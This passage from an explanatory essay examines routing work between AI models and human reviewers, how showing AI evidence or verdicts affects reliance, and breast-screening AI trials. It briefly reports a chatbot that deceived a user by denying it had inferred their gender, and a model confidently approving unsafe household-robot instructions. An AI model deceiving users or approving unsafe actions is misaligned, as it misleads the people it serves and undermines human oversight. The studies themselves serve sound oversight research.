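A larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), had less encouraging results. It collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The tasks included deciding whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Three people judged each item without help, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. The study compared this mainly with the answers of two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

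They define the *opportunity* as the share of items on which people are right and the AI is wrong, and the *risk* as the share on which the AI is right and people are wrong. With Sonnet, the opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of the items and people alone on 62.5%. A perfect router, which always picks a right answer if either Sonnet or people have one, would reach 78.0%. If people's errors had been independent of Sonnet's, both would have been wrong on only 13% of the items, and the perfect router would have reached 87%.

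A second AI model would have been less useful than people. On the held-out test items, a perfect router could reach 79.1% accuracy by choosing between Sonnet and people, but only 74.9% by choosing between Sonnet and Gemini. People were slightly less accurate than Gemini on these items, but their errors overlapped less with Sonnet's.

The perfect router is a generous standard, however, because its score includes lucky guesses. When choosing which of two replies a user had preferred, people were right 46% of the time and Sonnet 53%, both close to the 50% expected from chance. A perfect router would still score 70%. It would score 75% if it were choosing between two coin tosses, although no real router could know which coin was right.

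A real router gains only if it finds enough of the opportunity without taking on too much of the risk. If it sends people a share *a* of the opportunity items and a share *b* of the risk items, its accuracy is

$$\text{AI's accuracy} + a \times \text{opportunity} - b \times \text{risk}.$$

Items on which both sides are right, or both wrong, affect the cost but not the accuracy. For Sonnet and the human raters, the formula gives:

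| Opportunity items sent to people | Risk items sent to people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 65.3% (Sonnet alone) |
| 50% | 50% | 63.9% |
| 60% | 40% | 66.7% |
| 80% | 20% | 72.4% |
| All | None | 78.0% (perfect router) |

A router that is only somewhat better than chance, as in the third row, gains less than a point and a half.

Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and pairing of people with an AI. Even when they picked the best routing policy for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of people alone or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate.

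They also trained a router to predict directly whether people or a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, would do better, which is close to learning to defer. The router sent 95.8% of the questions to people. It got only 13 more right than people alone, out of more than 3,100, and did not consistently beat the better of the two across the datasets.

### Why did the fact-checkers do better?

The two studies disagree less than their main results suggest. Jain and colleagues compared one routing method with the AI alone. The average of −0.3 points includes weak confidence measures and people who had seen AI suggestions. It is also measured relative to whichever source was better on each dataset, and a service would have to know in advance which one that was.

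A closer comparison pools all 3,163 test items and uses people who had no help. A threshold on Sonnet's self-consistency then beat Sonnet alone by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Comparing Sonnet's self-consistency with the agreement among the three people gave a significant gain of 0.9 points, but people had to judge every item. Jain and colleagues gained 1.6 points.

Shi and colleagues still captured little of the 12 points available, perhaps partly because their confidence measures were weak. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. Self-consistency was based on only five answers per question, compared with an average of 33 usable runs per sentence in the fact-checking study. Five answers allow few levels of agreement, and a model that makes the same mistake all five times gets the highest confidence score.

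The range of tasks probably matters too. Jain and colleagues fitted one threshold to one task, whereas Shi and colleagues fitted each threshold to items from several datasets and then applied it to all eight datasets, including two that had contributed no items. Calibration made the confidence scores realistic on average across the datasets, but not within each one. A score of 80% could therefore mean quite a different chance of being right for a robot's instructions than for a trivia question.

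People also weren't always more accurate than the machine when its confidence was low. When no more than three of Sonnet's five answers agreed, people were right in 33 disagreements about cultural knowledge and Sonnet in 17. On a set of reasoning problems, Sonnet was right in 17 disagreements and people in 11.

The dataset most similar to the work of Jain and colleagues consists of factual questions that the models answered with web search. A threshold raised Sonnet's accuracy on these questions from 81.2% to 85.0%, a larger gain than in the original fact-checking study. But Gemini was right on 89.2% of them without a threshold, and adding one lowered its accuracy slightly. Fact-checking may therefore be well suited to routing, but the benefit also depends on which AI people work with. Neither team varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

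A different signal might work better than confidence. In the cultural knowledge test, each question came with several proposed answers, and the judge had to mark each one true or false. When Sonnet marked more than one answer true, people were right in 96 of their disagreements with it and Sonnet was right in 23. When Sonnet marked exactly one true, it was right in 133 disagreements and people were right in 20. Sending people only the questions where Sonnet marked several answers true would have raised accuracy from 73% to about 79%, whereas the best confidence-based method reached 74%.

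This calculation uses a pattern that the researchers found in the same data. The pattern may exist only because nearly all the questions had exactly one true answer, and it may not carry over to other tasks. Shi and colleagues asked a language model to route questions by their content, using rules based on what Xu and colleagues had found about the strengths of people and AI. On average, this routing did no better than the AI alone.

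### The errors that no person sees

A confidence threshold can't correct an error that the machine makes with high confidence. In the fact-checking study, the AI was wrong about roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences it kept. These mistakes made up about 60% of the errors that remained after routing. Even if people had judged their 280 sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have been 93.5%.

These hidden errors may be the most serious. In the household robot task, Sonnet approved some unsafe instructions in all five of its answers. People would have correctly refused 39 of them, but the router followed Sonnet because its answers were unanimous. Shi and colleagues compared a router based on self-consistency with two versions that used a language model. On the three datasets about safety and deception, all three missed the same 59% or so of the corrections that people could have made. On the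 other five datasets, the figure was 3% or 4%, depending on the AI model.

Raising the threshold would send people more of these errors, along with many items that the machine gets right and people get wrong. People could also check a random sample of what the machine keeps. A sample of one in twenty of the 1,638 sentences would contain about 82, of which the machine would have gotten around six wrong. Checking them would correct few errors, but it could reveal a large rise in the error rate that the machine's confidence didn't reflect.

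### How the person's queue changes

Routing also changes which items people receive. The human raters in the fact-checking study were right on 80.6% of all the sentences but only 71.3% of those in their queue. A planner who assumed they would stay at 80.6% would have predicted an overall accuracy of 90.6%, not the actual 89.3%. A service should test people on the kind of items they will receive after routing, and expect their average score to fall when routing begins, even if they work as well as ever.

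The prevalence of what people are looking for can change in either direction. Suppose again that 100 of the service's 10,000 patients have cancer:

| What the program decides | Scans left for radiologists | Cancers among them | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |
| The 7,000 scans that look healthiest, 5 of which show cancer | 3,000 | 95 | 3.2% |
| The same 7,000, plus the 80 most suspicious scans, 70 of which show cancer | 2,920 | 25 | 0.9% |

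In the second row, cancer is three times as common in the radiologists' queue as before. This should help them, since people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. In the third row, the program also takes the obvious cancers, so the radiologists search for a few subtle ones among thousands of healthy scans. The service could avoid this by leaving the 80 suspicious scans in the queue, which would add 80 readings.

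Jain and colleagues don't report how many of the sentences in the human queue were inaccurate, so it is unclear whether prevalence affected their raters. But the AI was wrong on 39.5% of the sentences in that queue, compared with 12.3% of sentences overall.

People may also judge an item differently when they know why they received it. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) tested this with data from wildlife conservation. People became significantly more accurate when they were told that the AI had deferred to them but were not shown its prediction. A router trained on how people work alone could therefore mispredict their accuracy once it starts sending them cases.

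Practice also changes people's performance. In the fact-checking study, the average accuracy of individual raters without AI help rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. Under the routing rule, as raters improve, they should receive more of the work. But raising the threshold from 0.62 to 0.70 to do this would have increased the final accuracy only from 90.3% to 90.4%.

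## What should a reviewer see of the machine's work, and when?

The program analyses a scan before it reaches the radiologist's queue. The service can then hide that analysis or show the radiologist some of it. Researchers call showing it assistance. Hiding the analysis keeps the radiologist's judgement independent but wastes anything useful the program found. The table lists the main forms of assistance, with invented examples for a scan that has a suspicious patch.

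| Form of assistance | What the radiologist might see |
|---|---|
| Verdict | "Recall this patient" |
| Confidence score | "62% sure" |
| Reasoning | "The patch has ragged edges and has grown, which suggests cancer" |
| Evidence only | The patch outlined beside the same area on an earlier scan, with no opinion |
| Several candidate answers | Cancer, scar or infection, with a reason for each |
| Two opposed arguments | A case for recall and a case for discharge |
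| Filled-in sub-tasks | "Size: 9 mm. New since last scan: yes. Edges: (blank)" |

A radiologist can accept a machine's verdict in a second, but if the machine only outlines a patch of the image, the radiologist has to draw a conclusion from it. *Show me the evidence* (2026) makes a similar distinction between remedies for over-reliance. Some get people to weigh the evidence themselves, while others, such as confidence scores, help them judge how reliable the system is.

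The choice is particularly awkward after routing, which sends the radiologist the scans that the program is likely to get wrong. The radiologist would therefore see the program's opinion on the scans where it is least trustworthy.

### Ten displays for fact-checkers

Jain and colleagues tested this on the queue from their routing experiment, the 280 sentences on which the AI had low confidence. They ran ten versions of the task, each with its own group of about 72 people. One group worked without help from the AI, and the other nine saw different parts of its output.

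The full output covered every step from web search to verdict. For a claim that strawberries provide much of the vitamin C a person needs, the AI listed its searches and quoted the figures it had found, 40 mg a day for adults and 58.8 mg in 100 g of strawberries. It then explained why the claim was accurate, gave its verdict and stated its confidence. People who saw only the evidence got the search results and quotations, and had to compare the figures themselves. All nine displays carried a warning that the AI could be misleading.

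| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations (evidence) | Better (79.3%) | No clear change (64.0%) |
| Reasoning or confidence, but no verdict (two versions) | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict | Better | No clear change |
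| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Better (86%) | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Better (84%) | Worse |
| Two opposed outputs | No clear change | No clear change |

Individuals who saw only the evidence were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for those without help. (One chart caption gives 69.3% for the group without help, but 67.3% fits the breakdown in the table.) No other display raised overall accuracy significantly.

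Adding the reasoning and verdict helped people more when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong, and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Overall accuracy with this display was 69.8%, which implies that people were right only about 45% of the time when the AI was wrong.

Showing reviewers the evidence may do less harm because the evidence can be sound even when the AI's verdict is wrong. If the AI misreads a quotation it has found, the reviewer may still read it correctly. A program also checked that every quotation was word for word, but nothing comparable checked the AI's reasoning.

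People who saw a confidence score with the verdict still followed the AI when it was wrong, even though every sentence in this queue had a score between 50% and 62%, which the display labelled as low. Confidence scores worked better in a study by Zhang and colleagues, cited in *First Impressions* (2026), where the scores helped people estimating house prices to trust a model more appropriately.

Showing people two opposed outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not, neither helped nor misled them much. This was a weak test of debate, because nobody had trained the AI to argue both sides and the display had twice as much text as the next longest display. People may have ignored the arguments.

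The case for evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Three other displays also helped when the AI was right and did no statistically clear harm when it was wrong, although people did slightly worse with them on the AI's errors and slightly better with evidence. The overall gain from evidence had a *p*-value of 0.023, but the researchers compared each of nine displays with no help. Even if no display had any effect, the chance of at least one result that strong would be almost one in five.

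Jain and colleagues also repeated part of the experiment with a bonus that doubled people's hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. In this version, people with evidence were right 72.4% of the time and people without help 68.9%, but the difference was not significant. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still followed its errors despite the bonus.

Every display also slowed people down, and search results without selected quotations slowed them most, perhaps because people had to find the useful passages themselves.

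### The effect of practice

Jain and colleagues then showed evidence to a larger group of 264 people so they could combine several ratings per sentence. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, compared with 71.3% for the unassisted majority in the first round. The AI decided the other 1,638 sentences. Accuracy across all 1,918 sentences was 91.3%, up from 89.3% with unassisted votes, which is about 38 fewer errors.

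Much of the improvement could have come from practice rather than evidence, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. Individuals with evidence were right 75.1% of the time in this round. In the next round, when people had still more practice, those without any help scored 74.1%.

That later wave tested three of the displays again:

| What people saw | Accuracy of the whole system |
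|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 90.3% |
| Evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

Evidence no longer made a significant difference. The fullest display cut individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Routing still worked, since all four systems beat the AI's 87.7%, but the service would have done better to hide the AI's verdict.

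A simple model shows why better reviewers have more to lose. Suppose people are right on a share *h* of the items, the AI is right on a share *a*, and people copy the AI on a random share *s*. Their accuracy changes by

$$s\,(a - h).$$

The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences. People without practice were right on 67.3%, so copying the AI on a random share *s* of the sentences would lower their accuracy by 6.8 × *s* points. Practised people were right on 74.1%, so the same copying would lower their accuracy by 13.6 × *s* points, twice as much. They lost 4.1 points, as they would have by copying the AI on a random 30% of the sentences. People without practice did slightly better with the full display than without it, so they must have been more selective about when to copy the AI than this model assumes.

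The same formula explains why a display can suit one set of items and not another. On all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right far more often than people, so even careless copying would have helped, but copying made results worse on the sentences left after routing. A service that tested its displays on ordinary scans might therefore pick the wrong one for its radiologists' queue, and a year later it might need to remove a display that helped its staff when they were new.

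### Candidate answers and filled-in sub-tasks

A machine can offer several possible answers instead of hiding its conclusion. Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation, on the 122 low-confidence questions from their routing study. People's accuracy rose by about ten percentage points to 38.3%, just above the AI's. The rise was 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and 5.3 points on those it got wrong, but the smaller rise was not statistically significant. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

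Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by offering up to three candidates in random order and hiding the AI's confidence, but it did not help much. When the AI's favourite answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who chose one of the candidates picked the right one only 11% of the time when judging whether an AI's message was deceptive, and 16% of the time when predicting which chatbot reply a user had preferred. Both tasks had two possible answers, so random guessing would have done better on these items. Since the order was random, people may have picked the wrong candidate because its explanation was more persuasive.

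In one conversation, a chatbot told a user that they were statistically less likely to have an eating disorder, which assumed that the user was male. It then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three people who judged this without help correctly called it deceptive. Of the three who saw the candidate readings, two chose "not deceptive", although one of the candidates was correct.

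The other approach divides a question into sub-tasks, with the machine filling in the answers it is confident about and leaving the rest to the person. Xu and colleagues' version raised accuracy by 10 points on factual searches and 25 points on questions about long texts, but did not improve it for spotting deception. Given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the AI might create sub-tasks about the gardening advice and none about whether the other AI was behaving suspiciously. Shi and colleagues therefore had the AI state the overall aim and explain how each sub-task served it.

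Their version often left people little to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, the AI filled in 96% of the sub-tasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it filled in all of them. People were mostly reviewing the machine's answers rather than supplying missing ones.

Showing people sub-tasks can also mislead them even when the machine's final answer is correct. One question asked for a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other people. The AI's final answer was right, but the display showed only sub-questions and some of their answers. Three people each started from a different displayed answer, and each named a different wrong director. Without help, one person in three had found the right one.

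### What an average hides

Shi and colleagues compared people's majority answers with those of the model that had helped them, working alone. They had Sonnet supply the candidate answers and Gemini the sub-tasks. (The figures for items the AI got right follow from their other results.)

| Help | People right when the AI was right | People right when the AI was wrong | People right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
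| None, compared with Sonnet | 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| None, compared with Gemini | 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| Sub-tasks from Gemini | 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

Candidate answers changed which items people got right, although the last column shows little difference in the average, and only a slight gain from sub-tasks. Among the 3,957 items, people corrected about 503 of Sonnet's errors alone but only about 283 with the candidates. With the candidates, they also answered correctly about 189 more of the items that Sonnet had already got right. The 220 lost corrections and the 189 gains almost cancel out in the average.

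They do not cancel out for a service that already has Sonnet's answers, because it gains nothing when a person repeats a right answer. The service was paying the person for corrections, and losing some of them lowers the perfect router's score from 78.0% to about 72.5%.

A person who copied all of Sonnet's answers would score 65.3%, better than people scored alone. That person would appear to use AI successfully but would never correct an error. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also distinguishes between complying with an accurate system and being able to tell its right advice from its wrong advice.

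How much is lost in practice depends on how the service uses people's answers. Real routers found few of the available corrections, so having fewer available would lower their accuracy less than a perfect router's. When Shi and colleagues had a router choose between Gemini and individuals helped by sub-tasks, accuracy was 0.5 points lower than when it chose between Gemini and unassisted individuals, but the difference could have been due to chance. If there is no router and the person's answer is final, overall accuracy is a reasonable measure as long as all errors do equal harm.

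Showing reviewers candidate answers or sub-tasks often does not help them. When people reviewed unsafe detailed plans for a household robot, they judged 89.7% correctly without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with sub-tasks. Help did improve their judgments of safe plans, but approving a dangerous plan is usually more serious than refusing a safe one.

Shi and colleagues ran a separate study for each kind of help and had no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Each kind of help also came from a different model, so the results cannot show which kind is better. On the factual searches, the assistants could not search the web, although the comparison models could. Poor advice probably explains much of the 26-point fall in people's accuracy on those questions when they saw candidate answers.

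Comparing groups by majority vote can also mislead when the groups differ in size. In an early version of the data, each factual question had about seven votes from people without help and about three from people with it. Majority votes from larger groups are more accurate, so working without help looked better than it was until the researchers removed the extra votes.

Some reviewers keep enough of their own judgement to benefit from a machine's advice. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people reviewing default judgments, which are court rulings against defendants who have not responded. The reviewers caught most of the AI's wrong recommendations, and they gained more from its right advice than they lost from its wrong advice. They generally did better than either the AI alone or people working without it.

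### Judging before seeing the advice

The service could also change when radiologists see the program's work. If they read the scan first, they have their own opinion to compare with the program's. Reading first is one of several techniques that psychologists call cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick, habitual decisions and make people think. Doctors and pilots already use some of them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives the examples of checklists, pauses during diagnosis and a requirement to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

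Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three such devices in an experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI, which was right about the ingredient 75% of the time, suggested replacements and explained them. Some people saw the suggestions immediately. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them.

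| How often people picked the right ingredient | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing device |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing devices more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, though people still did much worse than those who had never seen its advice. The overall averages hide this difference, as they did in the results of Shi and colleagues. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals. On the others, judging from the figures, people were right about 72% of the time with an immediate suggestion and about 67% with a forcing device. People who rejected more of the wrong advice also seem to have rejected some of the right advice.

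Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the AI errs. The devices raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when it was right, so by the break-even formula they raise average accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about 5 of 24 cases, or 21%. If people treated a more accurate AI in the same way, forcing them to think would lower average accuracy with a program that is right 95% of the time. It would suit a queue like the fact-checkers' much better, because the AI was wrong on 39.5% of the items there.

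Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three devices, so their experiment does not show that judging first is better than a short delay. A delay is simpler to add, and people can use it to form an opinion. But if radiologists only waited, a 30-second delay on each of 3,000 scans would waste 25 hours.

People may also dislike forcing devices, although in a direct comparison participants did not like the systems with these devices significantly less or find the task significantly harder. They did rate those systems as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64 for systems without them. Participants who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, which suggests that a service should not choose a display by asking its staff which one they prefer.

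The researchers also asked whether the devices mainly helped people who enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, only those people improved significantly on the stricter measure, which required the best replacement as well as the right ingredient. Both groups improved by similar amounts on the ingredient alone, from 8% to 29% in one and from 9% to 26% in the other.

Tests with doctors give less support to judging first. In the experiment with secretly altered mammogram grades, judging first did not stop radiologists from changing correct grades to match the AI's wrong ones. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians diagnosed cases with conventional resources or with an AI system that compared its opinion with theirs. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 9.9 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources, and those who gave their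 own opinion first scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between the two orders was not significant.

These scores are averages, so judging first could still help when the AI is wrong. But they suggest that the order matters less than some designers hope, at least when the system points out where the two opinions disagree.

Reviewers' attitudes to the source of an earlier opinion might also affect how much they defer to it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first reading when it came from an AI rather than a colleague. Reviewers who know that an opinion came from a machine may therefore defer to it less than the other experiments suggest.

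A more certain advantage of judging first is that it records what the reviewer thought before seeing the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts a case as over-reliance when a person's first answer was right, the AI's advice was wrong and the person changed their answer. Without a first answer, nobody can tell whether a person who agrees with the AI deferred to it or reached the same conclusion independently. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers don't collect a first answer and measure only whether people do better with the AI than alone.

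A service can also use the reviewer's first answer. If a radiologist spots a cancer and then changes their mind because of the program, the service could still send the scan to a second radiologist based on the original reading.

The drawback is that the radiologist has to read every scan in the queue before getting any help, so the program saves no reading time. The service could limit the extra work by showing the program's findings only when they disagree with the radiologist's. In the earlier example of a radiologist who is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases and a program that is right on 90%, the two would disagree on 26% of cases. But showing the radiologist anything, even the evidence alone, would then reveal that the program disagreed and, in a yes-or-no task, what its verdict was.

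## What have medical screening and exam marking learned from redividing their work?

Breast screening programmes have redivided their work between radiologists and computers twice since the late 1990s. The first time, software marked suspicious areas on mammograms and radiologists otherwise worked as before. The second time, software also determined how many radiologists read each mammogram.

### Marks on every mammogram

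Computer-aided detection (CAD) came first. A CAD program marks areas that might show cancer, and the radiologist decides which marks matter. US regulators approved CAD in 1998, but in 2001 American radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, began to pay extra for it. By 2008 radiologists were using CAD for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*). CAD came to cost over $400 million a year.

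The early evidence for CAD came mostly from laboratories, where researchers counted how many known cancers the program marked. Those counts are weak evidence of how well radiologists perform with CAD, because a radiologist also has to dismiss the wrong marks. Lehman and colleagues consider an optimistic case in which CAD raises detection by a fifth. CAD would then reveal about one extra cancer per 1,000 women, but the radiologist would also have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks on those women's mammograms.

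One study compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 129,807 that they read without it, all from ordinary American clinics between 2003 and 2009.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Share of healthy women cleared | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| In situ cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 1.2 | 0.9 |

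The only gain with CAD was in detecting cancers that had not yet spread into the surrounding tissue (in situ), some of which never would. The 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD detected a smaller share of cancers with it (83.3%) than without it (89.6%). Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this result. Clinics were not randomly assigned to use CAD, so their patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. But a study this large would probably have shown a large benefit if there were one. Lehman and colleagues also cite a 2008 meta-analysis of ten studies, which found that CAD led radiologists to recall more women without detecting significantly more cancers.

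When detection does rise, the radiologists may just have become more willing to recall people. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 cancers that emerged after a screening had found nothing. With CAD they recognised 42.1% of the cancers, up from 32.2%, but they also recalled 23.9% of the healthy women, up from 16.9%. Sensitivity (*d′*), calculated with the formula given earlier, was 0.50 without CAD and 0.51 with it, so almost all of the change was in their criterion.

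### Cancers that the computer did not mark

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied what readers do when CAD misses a cancer. They chose 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. In 20 of the cancers, CAD had either left the mammogram unmarked or marked only the wrong places. The readers had all taken part in an earlier British trial, so the team kept the number of cancers and the rate of false marks close to those in that trial to prevent the readers from noticing how badly CAD performed this time.

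Twenty readers using computer-aided detection (CAD) detected only 52% of the cancers. To check whether the cancers were just hard to see, the team gave the same cases to 19 other readers without CAD, who detected significantly more. The gap was widest for the cancers that CAD had failed to mark.

These look like omission errors, and they occurred even though the readers had been trained to examine the films before looking at the marks. However, the team planned the second experiment only after seeing the results of the first, so it could not randomly assign readers to the two groups. CAD also missed two-thirds of the cancers in this set, about twice the share it missed in the earlier trial.

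In that earlier trial, 50 readers had judged 180 cases both with and without CAD, and the original analysis found that CAD had no significant effect on average. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, suspected that two opposite effects were offsetting each other in that average. They measured each reader's skill as the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, both without CAD, and each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD.

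CAD raised the 44 less skilled readers' detection of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, or about 0.7 more cancers found per reader. It lowered the six most skilled readers' detection of the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 percentage points, or about 2.2 more cancers missed per reader.

The second figure is based on six people, and its confidence interval runs from 3 to 26 points. The researchers also set the group boundaries after looking at the data. Some of the six may have been lucky in the session without CAD and would have done worse the second time anyway. The researchers checked for this and thought it unlikely to matter much.

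In related analyses, the team found that CAD's errors were correlated with the readers' errors. CAD tended to miss cancers that people also found difficult, so it helped least where they most needed help. A good reader who is unsure about a faint shadow may take the lack of a CAD mark as a second opinion that nothing is there.

### One reader or two

Two radiologists read each mammogram in most European screening programmes, and many countries are short of radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify which mammograms needed two readers. It randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers without AI. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) describes the procedure and the results for the first 80,000 women.

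In the AI group, a program scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were supposed to turn the marks on only after reading the images without them. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, they were told to recall the woman unless the program was obviously wrong.

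| AI's score | Examinations | Radiologists | Marks available | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | No | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | Yes | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | Yes | 208 | 72.3 |

The program failed to score another 306 examinations, which got the usual two readers. The sorting was effective, since 85% of the cancers that the AI group's radiologists found were in the 7% of examinations that got two readers by design.

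*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results for all 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening, either before the next one or within two years. The counts of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

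| | AI-supported | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. Lång and colleagues assume a rate of 50 readings an hour, which would save about 970 hours. Nobody measured the actual time, and a reading with AI marks may take longer than one without.

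The result for interval cancers is less clear. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the upper limit of 18% is just below that threshold. Diagnostic Imaging quotes Gommers as saying that the trial was not powered to show an improvement.

There may not have been much room to reduce interval cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked back at the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 31% of cases. If the same was true in Sweden, better reading could have prevented at most about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in the group without AI. A reduction of 11, if real, would then be considerable.

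Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the other group, but only 11 fewer were found afterwards. Because the groups were assigned at random, they should have started with about the same number of cancers, yet by the end of the follow-up doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Chance may explain part of this difference of 65. The rest would be cancers that would otherwise have been found later or never caused trouble.

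This inflates the sensitivity figure. If the total had been 355 cancers, as in the other group, 82 interval cancers would have meant that screening found 77% rather than 80.5%. That is still higher than the other group's 73.8%, but the advantage is about half as large.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes the extra cancers as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Hernström and colleagues also found no increase in the least dangerous in situ cancers. Among invasive cancers, however, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. The next screening round should provide better evidence, because if AI found dangerous cancers earlier, radiologists should find fewer of them in the AI group.

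### Which change found the extra cancers?

The trial changed several things at once. Using fewer second readers explains the lower workload but is unlikely to explain the increase in cancers found. The more likely reasons are the marks, the risk scores, the instruction to recall the riskiest women, and the sorting itself, which changed how common cancer was in each queue.

Lång and colleagues deliberately included the risk scores so that radiologists would shift their criterion according to the AI's evidence, as the contingent criterion model recommends. They expected radiologists to miss fewer cancers when they knew an examination was high-risk, and to recall fewer healthy women when they knew it was low-risk. About one in 14 women with a score of 10 turned out to have cancer, compared with about one in 200 in the group without AI. Shifting the criterion in this way could explain how detection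 rose while false positives stayed level. When the 19 radiologists used CAD, they recalled more people both with and without cancer.

Two other studies offer a rough comparison with MASAI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI's results. Examinations with high AI scores went to a consensus meeting, where radiologists discuss doubtful cases. Hernström and colleagues report that in this study and a Hungarian one, one reader plus AI found only 4–5% more cancers than two readers without it. They suggest that the increase may have been larger in MASAI because its radiologists had the AI's information while reading. But MASAI also used different software, so the comparison can't show whether this was the reason.

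A trial with four groups could separate the effects of sorting and marks. One group would have both, one only sorting, one only marks, and one neither. It would cost less to run the program on the mammograms of the women who were screened without AI, which nobody did during the trial. If the AI group's advantage was mostly among women with a score of 10, the extra cancers must have been found because of how radiologists read the queue of mammograms with that score.

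MASAI's program was probably also better than the older ones. The CAD program that Alberdi and colleagues studied averaged about two marks per case, whereas MASAI's marks were available for only about 30% of examinations. Radiologists who see fewer false marks have less reason to ignore the rest, so we can't conclude from the two episodes that the division of labour alone turned a failure into a success.

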